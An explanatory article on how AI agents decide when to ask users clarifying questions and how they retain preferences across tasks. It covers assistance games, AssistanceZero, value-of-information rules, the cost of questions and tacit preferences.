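# How AI agents learn a user's preferences from clarifying questions over successive tasks

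## How an agent learns what one user wants by asking

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as booking a flight, buying shoes or editing a file. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it act. Users give agents tasks in ordinary language, and their requests leave things out. The agent can guess what the user wants, or it can ask a clarifying question, which is a question about something the request left open. If it serves the same person many times, it can keep the answers so that it has less to ask later.

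An agent learns mostly preferences from the questions it asks a user. A preference is what the user would choose among the options a task offers, including how the agent should help as well as what the result should be.

### Why a request leaves the choice open

Many different tickets would satisfy the request "Book me a flight to New York." *AcCoRD* (2026), a test for shopping and travel agents, uses a similar request to show how many different things can be missing. The user may have forgotten to give the dates. They may insist on a certain price but be flexible about layovers. They may have a budget that no available flight can meet, so that somebody has to negotiate. Or they may realise that they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. Telling people to write better requests would not help in this last case, because nobody can state a preference they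 have not yet formed. It would also do little to reveal tacit preferences, which guide a person's choices but which the person has not stated and may be unable to state.

The flight request is clear, but it leaves out details the model needs. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls this kind of request underspecified and distinguishes it from an ambiguous one, which can be read in more than one way. A model can complete an underspecified request by filling in the missing details without asking, and nothing in the result then tells the user that the model guessed.

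Users do leave out details that an agent needs. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that writes research reports. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a request after seeing an answer, the final wording added information. The additions included limits such as a period or place (45% of the 176), precise technical terms (37%), and preferences about the answer (33%). The sample is small and covers only reworded requests, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is overall. Wen and colleagues also removed such details from benchmark questions and tested three research agents on them. The reports cited their sources as accurately as before but met the original need less well. Removing a preference did less damage than removing a limit or a technical term, often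 too little to measure, which suggests that an agent need not ask about every missing detail.

A more capable model can better predict what makes a sensible flight connection, and where most people want the same thing, that may be enough. But greater capability doesn't help the agent choose a seat if half of all travellers prefer the aisle, half prefer the window, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which this user prefers. Any model would then choose wrong half the time, because only the user has the missing information.

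Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Suppose that the user's preferences stay fixed over *T* tasks, and that a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, meaning that even the best possible guess goes wrong with probability at least ε₀. An agent that never asks before acting then makes at least ε₀γ*T* mistakes on average, a number that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If the agent instead asks *k* questions on each ambiguous task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly into *m* groups, its chance of error on that task is at most *m*⁻ᵏ and can be much lower. With ten flights and an even split between aisle and window, an agent that never asks books five wrong seats on average, while one that asks "aisle or window?" before each booking is expected to book none. In the paper, whether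 a task counts as ambiguous depends on what the agent knows at that moment, so an agent whose user complains about the first window seat faces fewer ambiguous tasks afterwards, even if it never asks.

Experiments mostly support the argument. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four models ambiguous trivia questions, database queries and chart requests. A simulated user, meaning a program (usually a language model with a hidden profile) that stands in for a person, told the model whenever its answer broke one of the user's specifications. On the database queries, the small model Phi-4 ended up right 45% of the time and the much stronger GPT-5.4 66% of the time, yet they made almost the same number of wrong assumptions per conversation (0.98 and 0.89). The numbers were also close on charts (1.32 and 1.16). On trivia, the stronger model made fewer wrong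 assumptions (0.81 against 1.13), perhaps because general knowledge is more useful there for judging which reading a person is likely to mean. All four models tended to answer immediately instead of asking.

That habit works badly when the preferences are personal. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a travel-planning test that also used simulated users, the best of eleven models uncovered only about 26% of the user's preferences by asking, when it could recommend one option for each part of the trip. Those models are now old, but a year later the strongest of the five models in *AcCoRD*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still satisfied every preference of its simulated users in fewer than 30% of cases. Instructing the models to reason about what they did not know made little difference.

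### The cycle, from one task to the next

Suppose an assistant books travel and arranges meetings for one user over twenty tasks. At the start, it does not know which seat the user prefers, how much they will spend on a hotel, or when it may send messages without asking.

The first task is to book the flight to New York. The assistant checks its memory, where it keeps what it has learned about the user, and finds it empty, so it must either ask or act without asking. The choice depends on how much an answer would improve the booking on average (the value of information) and how much time, effort and privacy the user would give up by answering, measured in the same units as the improvement. The assistant asks which seat the user prefers, and the user says aisle. It books an aisle seat and stores the answer. When the fourth task is another flight, it finds the stored answer and books without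 asking.

The assistant learns from corrections as well as answers. A correction is anything the user says or does after an action to show that it was not what they wanted. Suppose the sixth task is to move a meeting, and the assistant emails the other people involved without checking first. The user replies that they wanted to see the message before it went out. The assistant stores this correction, and the next time it moves a meeting, it shows the user a draft before emailing anyone.

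As the assistant accumulates notes, it can take on more autonomy, meaning it makes more decisions without asking first. Notes also go out of date. A user who changes employer may have a smaller hotel budget, which makes the stored figure wrong. Such a change is called preference drift.

Liang and colleagues built an agent around this cycle and tested it on simulated users. In one test, the agent fetched and placed household and office objects for forty of them, first with feedback and then on new requests without it. An agent with no memory got 32% of the new requests right. One that could ask beforehand and remember the answers got 54%, one that learned only from corrections got 68%, and one that did both got 70%. The order was the same when the agent shopped for products, but the gains were smaller, with 28% right without memory and 41% with both. The agent therefore learned more from corrections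 than from questions, probably because it asks only when it notices that it lacks something, whereas the user objects to a wrong action whether or not the agent had doubts. But questions prevented many of the early mistakes that the correction-only agent had to make to learn.

### Facts, preferences about results, and preferences about help

The assistant's memory will come to hold three kinds of information. The first is facts about the user, such as their home airport or the name on their passport. The second is preferences about results, such as an aisle seat or a hotel under a certain price. The third is preferences about how the assistant helps, such as the rule about showing a draft before sending it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this third kind interaction preferences and list fourteen, including tone, how much explanation to give, how the agent should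 request missing information, and when it may act or contact the user on its own.

It helps to distinguish facts, preferences about results and interaction preferences because an agent learns them in different ways and makes different mistakes with them. It can often look up a fact in a calendar or an old booking. A preference about results usually has to come from the user, but mistakes show in the outcome, and the user can point out that a seat is wrong. Interaction preferences are harder to detect. An assistant can book exactly the right hotel, and so succeed by any measure of task success, but still annoy its user with three needless confirmations. People seldom state these preferences outright, and they may want different things at work and at home. For example, a user may let the agent message colleagues freely but want it to check before sending any message to family.

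Software that remembers the first two sorts well may not help with the third. Li and colleagues tested three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages. In tests with simulated users, agents with these systems chose the right way of helping about half the time, no more often than agents with no memory. The searches returned what earlier tasks had been about, but seldom how the user had reacted to the help.

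### Learning within a conversation and learning that lasts

A session is one continuous exchange between user and agent. Within a session, a language model needs no extra mechanism to use an answer, because the user's words are still in the text it is working from. If the user says "aisle" and then asks for the return flight, the model can read the earlier reply. After the session ends, only what the agent saved to memory remains.

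Much of the research on clarifying questions covers only a single session. As Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *MultiSessionCollab*, this makes sense for a new user, but someone who returns every week will tire of giving the same answers. In their study, 100 simulated users each brought an agent twenty problems, one per session. Each user had three interaction preferences and objected whenever the agent violated one. After every session, the agent wrote down what it had learned. Success rates generally rose and objections fell, with the steepest gains in the early sessions. A smaller study with 19 real people, over three sessions each, suggested a similar trend, although participants found that agents had trouble applying preferences from one kind of work to another.

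These systems usually retain what they learn by updating stored notes rather than the model itself. For example, the voice assistant in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) keeps personal memory separate from its task records. It adapts to the user by changing the text the model reads at the start of a session, never the model's weights. The user's current request overrides anything in memory, and stated preferences override inferred ones.

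### The assistance game

An agent asks questions to make fewer mistakes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem of learning what a person wants as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. At every step both players receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ, the robot's action *a*ᴿ, and θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a belief about it, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the different things the human might want.

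The robot's score depends on θ, so it benefits from anything that reveals θ, such as an answer, a glimpse of the human at work, or an objection. It would score worse if it ignored a correction, so nobody has to program it separately to be curious or obedient. The robot also learns to serve the human's desires without adopting them. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to get that person coffee, not to want some itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two players can do as well as possible using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so in principle the robot can discard the record of past exchanges once it has updated its belief.

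The human has a reason to teach, which can mean acting differently than they would alone. In an example from the same work, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human barely prefers paperclips. A human who doesn't take the robot into account makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that paperclips matter more and makes ninety, worth 45.9. If the human made one of each instead, they would give up 0.02, but a robot that recognised this as a sign of near-indifference would make fifty of each, worth 50. Similarly, a traveller who says "aisle, but I don't mind much" tells the assistant not to pay extra for an aisle seat.

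Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace a machine's misalignment entirely to what it has not learned about its principal. People often compare an agent in this position to a new employee, but an employee may also be misaligned because they have desires of their own.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when they were tiny, with perhaps ten things the human might want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes on a much larger one, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. A player builds a house from one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and an assistant helps without knowing which. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

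A standard learning algorithm failed here. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, one part of the neural network predicts what the finished house looks like, another predicts what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated player modelled on recordings of five people. They compared it with one that had learned by imitating a human expert.

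| Simulated player with | Share of house finished | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation-trained assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house under four conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself.

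This is good evidence that an agent can learn a complicated goal from watching and correction. But the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so the result is not evidence about learning from questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a common way of training language models discourages clarifying questions. Developers train the models to produce replies that people rate highly, but people usually rate one reply at a time, so a question's rating does not count the better answer it leads to a turn later. The Minecraft experiments did not test this, because the rival assistant had learned by imitation and not from ratings. Another finding is consistent with their argument. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when simply given the question. So the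 models lack the habit of asking more than the ability to recognise ambiguity, and training can instil the habit. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with Large Language Models*, trained GPT-3 on examples of when to ask and when to answer, and its answers became more accurate than those of a version that could not ask.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model through an assistance game in which messages are the moves, one model plays a user with a task, and another judges at the end of the conversation whether the task is done. Others have since adapted the game. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user's goals change and describes them in plain language, whereas the original game fixes θ from the start. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information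 Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats requests, questions, answers and corrections as the moves, and subtracts a penalty from the shared reward for the user's effort in reading and replying. With this penalty, an agent no longer gains from asking everything it could, so it has to estimate the value of each question. The paper also reports that, with simulated users, ordinary reasoning models generally sought less clarification as their reasoning effort increased; the extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing the answer.

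## Deciding which questions are worth asking

A request for a flight leaves dozens of details open, but most of the answers would not change which ticket the agent buys. An agent can use decision theory to pick out the questions that matter, by weighing the value of information against the burden of asking. The calculation is simplest when the agent considers only the current task.

### What one answer is worth

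Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take the rule from a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and apply it to language-model agents. As before, θ stands for what the user wants, and *b*(θ) is the agent's belief about it. *U*(θ, *a*) is how good action *a* would be for a user who wants θ. An agent that acts now picks the action with the best average result, so the value of acting now is

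*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

A question may bring any of several answers *y*, each with probability *p*(*y*), and each would turn the belief into a new one, *b*ʸ. The value of information is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ʸ) − *V*(*b*).

For each question it is considering, the agent subtracts the asking cost from this figure. It then asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero.

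Suppose the assistant booking the flight to New York is 70% sure, from what it knows of travellers in general, that the user wants an aisle seat. The right seat is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.6, since a traveller in the wrong seat still gets to New York. If the assistant books an aisle seat without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If it asks first, it will book the right seat and get the full value of 1, so the answer is worth 0.12. If the effort of reading and answering the question takes away 0.15, the assistant should book without asking.

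Now suppose the ticket is non-refundable and the assistant is unsure which of two dates the user means. It is again 70% sure, but the wrong date is worth −4 because the user will have to buy another ticket. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5. An answer that guarantees the right date raises this to 1, a gain of 1.5, which is ten times the penalty for asking. The assistant is as uncertain as before, so the change in the answer's value comes entirely from the higher stakes.

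Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, an answer can never be expected to make the agent's decision worse, provided that asking leaves its options unchanged, because the agent could always ignore the answer. But an answer often has no value, because the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied. This can be true even of information that sounds important. In one planning task in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a manufacturer blends candy, and the agent's records have the wrong prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. Maltose is worth asking about because its true price does change the best blend.

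Tang and colleagues used this distinction to test four leading models on 43 planning tasks. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not, using a solver to determine exactly which were which. A simulated user, whose replies the researchers modelled on sessions with 19 real people, answered the models' questions. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not, so the value of an answer only slightly influenced what they asked. When they had to ask for facts, 58–98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start.

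The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In another of these tasks, the agent plans rides for two vehicles, one of which has to be back by 10:00. Learning about this deadline matters a lot to an agent that knows only the records, but barely changes the plan once the agent knows the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride, however, makes a difference only in combination with the other facts, so an agent that values one question at a time would dismiss asking about it as worthless. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes looking one question ahead as a common simplification, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is a much harder planning problem. The method of Dong and colleagues also looks only one question ahead.

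### Simpler rules

Many agents use a simpler method, such as asking a fixed number of questions. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's Deep Research, which always asked one round of clarifying questions before searching. A fixed number is bound to be too many for some requests and too few for others.

The agent can also use a confidence threshold, asking questions until it is, say, 90% sure of what to do. This adapts to how uncertain the agent is but ignores how serious a mistake would be. The agent in the example was 70% sure of both the seat and the date, so no threshold gives the right decision for both. A 90% threshold makes it ask about both, and a 60% threshold makes it ask about neither.

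A third approach picks the question with the highest information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty the answer removes, measured in bits. Asking about the seat removes 0.88 bits. Asking whether the user's favourite colour is red or blue removes a full bit if the assistant has no idea which it is, so the colour question ranks higher even though no booking depends on it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information reduces to information gain if the agent's only reward is being certain.

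Dong and colleagues compared the value rule with fixed numbers of questions and confidence thresholds on four kinds of task with simulated users: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight, and shopping from a vague request. To apply the value rule, the agent assigned a probability to each thing the user might want, proposed a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and re-estimated the probabilities for each possible reply. The researchers tried the simpler rules at several settings and used the best results for comparison. The value rule, which has no setting to tune, did as well or better in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task with GPT-4.1, an agent using the value rule asked 1.5 questions on average and recommended flights as well as one that always asked four.

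Two conversations from the same work show why. In one the agent had to guess an animal, and in the other it had to diagnose a disease. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, and each question carried the same penalty. Using the value rule, the agent stopped after eight questions about the animal and guessed correctly, though it was only 55% confident. With a 90% confidence threshold, it kept asking until the seventeenth question. For the disease, the agent stopped after nine questions under the threshold and gave a wrong diagnosis, but under the value rule it asked thirteen and gave the right one. Because these conversations were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, they help explain the overall result but add little evidence for it.

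The value rule did worst when the penalty for asking was high, which is when it should have been most useful. In one series of guessing games, Dong and colleagues gradually raised the per-question penalty. The value rule did best at the three lowest penalties. At 0.10 per question, it scored 1.38, while a 50% confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The agent kept asking questions even when the penalty outweighed the benefit, which suggests that it overestimated what it would learn.

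That is a fault in the agent's estimates, and the formula cannot correct it. Ding and colleagues tested the estimates and the decisions separately. They gave a small model a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize, and the model can either check a box, which shrinks the prize, or commit to a guess. When given the probabilities, the model could follow the best strategy. But models are bad at estimating those probabilities. On questions about obscure facts, a model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. The difference fell to about 3 points after the researchers adjusted the stated confidence using a record of how often the model had been right before. Their agents were deciding whether to look something up or test some code, and no user was involved. But an agent that serves one person for months could keep the same sort of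 record of its guesses about that person.

### What a question costs

The penalty for asking is just as hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, but some questions are more annoying than others. A customer exchanging an item will be much more annoyed if the agent asks them to confirm their only order, which it could have looked up, than if it asks whether a particular replacement would do.

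*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by giving each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A language model judges both. People were then shown pairs of conversations that contained equally many questions. When they found one conversation more of an effort, it was the one with the higher score 75% of the time. The score is therefore better than a simple count of questions, though it still often differs from people's judgments.

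The same researchers gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, and limited how many optional questions each could ask. A limit of one to three questions cut the burden on the user by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned with no limit, so most of the questions had added little to the reward. The researchers also tried a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues, which did not reduce the burden (30.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 for agents that asked freely). The adapted rule weighed the burden of a question against how much the agent would learn about the user's needs, which made it closer to information gain than to the value of information. It shared information gain's weakness, so its failure is not strong evidence against the value of information.

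A limit on the number of questions still leaves the agent to choose which ones to ask. When Zhang and colleagues had the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said and what its tools had found, the cost fell by another 13%, with little loss of reward. The agent could answer some of the most wasteful questions itself, and it can identify these without estimating any probabilities.

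Even with a good measure of effort, someone has to decide how much effort a better result is worth. Using 0.15 in the seat example assumes that the user would accept a slightly worse seat to avoid the question, and another user might not. Zhang and colleagues do not set a trade-off between reward and effort, and report the two separately.

### When acting first is better

An agent can often correct a wrong guess, which the seat example did not allow for. Suppose the assistant can change the seat for free until departure, and the user always notices and reports a wrong seat, which takes as much effort as answering a question (0.15). Asking takes 0.15 of the user's effort every time. Booking an aisle seat and waiting takes 0.15 only in the 30% of cases where the guess is wrong, or 0.045 on average, and the user ends up in the same seat. Acting first is therefore better unless the mistake is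 hard to undo or the user is likely to miss it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this possibility in their method, REVOIR. The agent keeps a few guesses about what the user wants, each written in plain language and weighted by how well it fits the conversation. It simulates the user's reply to each question it might ask. If the user can correct it, the agent also simulates the correction it would receive if it acted immediately. It then chooses to ask or act, whichever has the higher net value.

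REVOIR should ask fewer questions when the user can correct its answers, and it did so in one setup with ambiguous trivia questions and a simulated user. A small model using the method asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could object, it asked 2.4 and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. With a rule that asked until uncertainty was low enough, the number of questions instead rose from 3.9 to 9.9. REVOIR's reduction depended on how many messages the user would tolerate. When only short messages carried no penalty, it asked few questions in either case, and the total number of questions and corrections did not fall. Real users may also correct less than simulated ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to judge some of the same conversations, and these people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated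 user rejected.

A version of REVOIR that pursued information gain asked 8.2 questions, compared with 5.2 for the original under the same message limit, but its final answers were no better.

The method's most impressive result comes from ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. These are the figures for users whose preferences the agents had not met before:

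| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, shown examples of other users' preferences | 56% | 2.0 |
| Told the user's preferences | 66% | 0 |

For users whose preferences were among the examples, REVOIR reached 59%, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned agent, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

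The value rule explains only part of these results. In the versions in the table, the agent tracked each possible preference separately. When it tracked whole sets of preferences and saw no examples, REVOIR satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary agent that chose its questions freely. The rule depends on the agent's list of things the user might want, and a belief about complete sets of preferences seems too coarse to identify a useful question.

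Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less the harder they reasoned. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers did not steadily improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several readings of a question in one answer instead of asking which was meant. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. This approach scored very well because the scoring did not penalise long answers, and it may be what some people want from a search engine. An agent that books flights can't do the same, because the user needs only one ticket.

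### Counting later tasks

Everything so far values an answer by what it does for the current task. An agent with a memory can use the answer again, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, work out how this changes the calculation. They call the problem active preference acquisition. If the agent is at task *t* of *T*, the value of learning a missing preference *m* is

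PPV(*m*) = E[Σ Δ*U*(τₖ; *m*)] − *C*(*m*),

where the sum runs over the later tasks τₖ, from *k* = *t* + 1 to *T*, and Δ*U* is how much better the agent would do on each one if it knew *m*. PPV stands for prospective personalization value. The user pays the asking cost *C* once, while the benefit comes back every time the answer is useful. If each relevant task gains the same amount *g*, the question pays for itself when the expected number of relevant tasks is more than *C*/*g*.

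In the paper's example, knowing a preference improves each task that uses it by 0.05, and asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15. Three uses only offset the penalty, but four bring a total gain of 0.20, so the question is worth asking. An agent that considers one task at a time compares 0.05 with 0.15 and never asks, however many tasks follow. Waiting until a task needs the preference does not help, because the gain on that task is still only 0.05.

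The decision about the seat question changes too. For one flight, the answer was worth 0.12 and the penalty for asking was 0.15, so the assistant booked without asking. The break-even point is 0.15/0.12, or 1.25 flights, so two flights are enough to justify the question. If the user will take three flights over the twenty tasks, the answer is worth 0.36, more than twice the penalty. This is why the assistant in the earlier example was right to ask about the seat on its first task.

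Multiplying by the number of flights assumes that the agent would not learn the preference without asking and that the answer will still apply to later flights. If the agent would learn from the user's complaint about the first wrong seat, asking prevents only one mistake. A user who wants the aisle on a short flight may also want the window overnight, and if the answer is good only for this flight, its value goes back to 0.12. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied how people responded to questions about software interface design and, within three sessions, could not identify design preferences stable and specific enough to carry over to another context. One participant liked "clean layouts" in general, which did not settle what any particular screen should do. People were more consistent about how they liked to be asked. A seat preference is probably steadier than a taste in layouts,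 but an agent should count only the future tasks to which the answer is likely to apply.

### Testing the longer view

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 180 synthetic users. Each had 27 attributes, such as a hotel budget or a preferred meeting time, and the agent could see about half of them at the start. The tasks covered travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work events. Because all the options and preferences were artificial, the researchers could calculate exactly how good each choice was for each user, without a person or a model to judge it.

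The agent estimated the value of a question by trying out sample tasks of each kind. For every answer the user might give, it checked whether its choice would change and by how much the result would improve. It multiplied the average gain by the number of such tasks it expected, subtracted the cost, and asked the questions that gave the most value for their cost, within a limit for each task. These were the averages over ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1:

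| Policy | Questions | Total task score | Net utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Asks everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Values only the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Counts later tasks | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Knows the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

An agent that asked everything did almost as well on the tasks as possible, but its users would still have been better off with an agent that asked nothing. Letting a language model pick the facts "most worth knowing" helped only a little. It asked 11.3 questions and ended with a score of 5.631, partly because it asked about every attribute the researchers had added as a distraction, such as a favourite colour. The method that took later tasks into account asked about none of these.

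Counting later tasks gave an advantage of 0.091 over considering only the current one, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage was small because most of the valuable preferences are worth asking about for their first use alone, and both methods find those. The methods differ on preferences that are worth asking about only if the agent uses them repeatedly. Over twenty tasks, these made up 34% of the missing preferences that were worth asking about and within the agent's limit. The method that considered only the current task learned 10 of these 198 preferences, and the one that looked ahead learned 159. Among the 120 users who had at least one such preference, looking ahead gained 0.263 over twenty tasks, which was significant after correction. With five tasks or fewer, looking ahead had no measurable benefit, consistent with the break-even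 formula.

These simulated users answered questions but did not correct the agent's choices, so an agent that also learns from corrections would probably gain less. Forecasting each user's tasks also made little difference, since net utility was practically the same (6.760) when the researchers told the agent to treat every kind of task as equally likely. That may be because the test spread tasks so evenly across kinds. A user who flies every week and never eats out would be a harder test of the forecast.

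The last row of the table is a reference policy that no real agent could follow, since it had access to every hidden preference and every future task. Before the answers were known, 198 preferences were worth learning on average because they would be used repeatedly. Over twenty tasks, the reference policy learned only 89 of these but got more benefit from them than the practical method got from the 159 it learned. The reference policy could skip questions whose answers would not change what the assistant did. For example, an assistant that is 70% sure that the user prefers an aisle seat will usually hear "aisle" and book the seat it would have booked anyway.

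Some of the practical agent's extra questions are therefore unavoidable because it cannot know the answer in advance, and a user who finds a question pointless may be wrong to conclude that the agent should not have asked it. But some were mistakes. About 39% of the agent's questions over ten tasks improved none of those tasks, compared with 3% for the reference policy, and its ranking of which preferences mattered agreed only weakly with the true one. Wang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gap comes from each cause. Still, it follows that the number of preferences an agent has learned is a poor measure of how well it asks questions.

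### An opening interview or questions along the way

If answers are useful for many tasks, an agent can collect them all at the beginning. Recommendation services have long done this by asking new users to rate a few items before they see any suggestions. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2025) proposes a version for shopping agents and tests it with simulated users. The agent starts each session with a five-turn interview about things like brand, price and urgency, then searches without asking anything further. One argument for this design is that the user may not be available later.

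An interview gives each answer the most time to be useful and interrupts the user only once, but the agent has to choose its questions when it knows least about what the user will need. In Wang and colleagues' test, the policy that asked everything was in effect an exhaustive interview, since it learned each of the 198 preferences before the first task that used it, and it had the worst result in the table. Asking five questions would do far less harm than asking thirteen. But if the agent asks five in every session, it will soon be asking about things it already has in memory or does not need.

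The reference policy suggests that an agent can usually wait to ask about a preference until a task calls for it. Under that policy, the agent learned none of the 198 preferences before the task that first required them. The researchers had it wait whenever waiting had no disadvantage, so this shows only that the agent lost nothing by waiting, not that early questions are harmful. The assistant can consider all the user's future flights when deciding whether to ask about the seat, but still wait to ask until the user wants a flight. By then it knows that the answer will be useful at least once, and the user can see why it is asking.

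In a few cases, the reference policy did ask a question before it was needed, because two questions would have been too much for one task. One user's restaurant booking required both a meal budget and a maximum distance, so the policy asked about the distance one task earlier. An agent might also ask at the start about something nearly every task will use, such as the user's home airport, if it can't look that up.

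Within a single long task, the case for asking early is much stronger, because work done on a wrong assumption may be wasted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer falls as an agent works through a long job. Answers about the goal lost nearly all their value by 10% of the way through, while answers about missing inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, an agent that stopped to ask did worse than one that never asked. When current models chose when to ask, none of them asked within the best period, and in 52% of sessions the agent asked too much.

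## Wording questions about preferences people have not put into words

The obvious way to ask about a hotel budget is "How much do you want to spend?", which assumes that the user has a figure in mind and can report it. Many people have never settled on one. They may know only that they paid $210 last time and didn't mind, or that a $150 hotel was grim.

### Why people cannot always say what they prefer

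Some of what guides a choice is tacit. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how they do it. Most people can recognise a friend at a glance, but any description they gave would also fit many other people. Polanyi was writing about skills and recognition, but preferences can also be tacit. A traveller may look at photographs of a hotel and know at once that they would hate staying there, yet be unable to say which details put them off.

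Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as votes on jokes, prizes for papers and decisions to accept code. One model predicted the judgments from written criteria and automatic checks, and another learned directly from the texts and the judgments. The first model captured at least 85% of what the second could predict in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. So most of these preferences can be put into words, at least when software searches many examples for the right criteria, but a user answering an agent's question has no such help. The study covers only preferences that groups share, and its method does not separate an individual's taste from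 noise, so it cannot show how much of that taste is tacit.

In other cases the user has no settled preference and forms one in response to the question. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 article by the psychologist Slovic, reviews two decades of experiments on this. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book of the same title about how people build preferences on the spot from the cues available.

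In one of the experiments, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Economists suspected a flaw in the method, and two of them listed thirteen possible problems, but this reversal between choice and price still appeared in their tests. It disappeared only in later experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

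Slovic explains the reversal partly by the format of the answer. People give more weight to a feature that is in the same units as their answer, so they focus more on the winnings when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. When some of the prizes were film passes and dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

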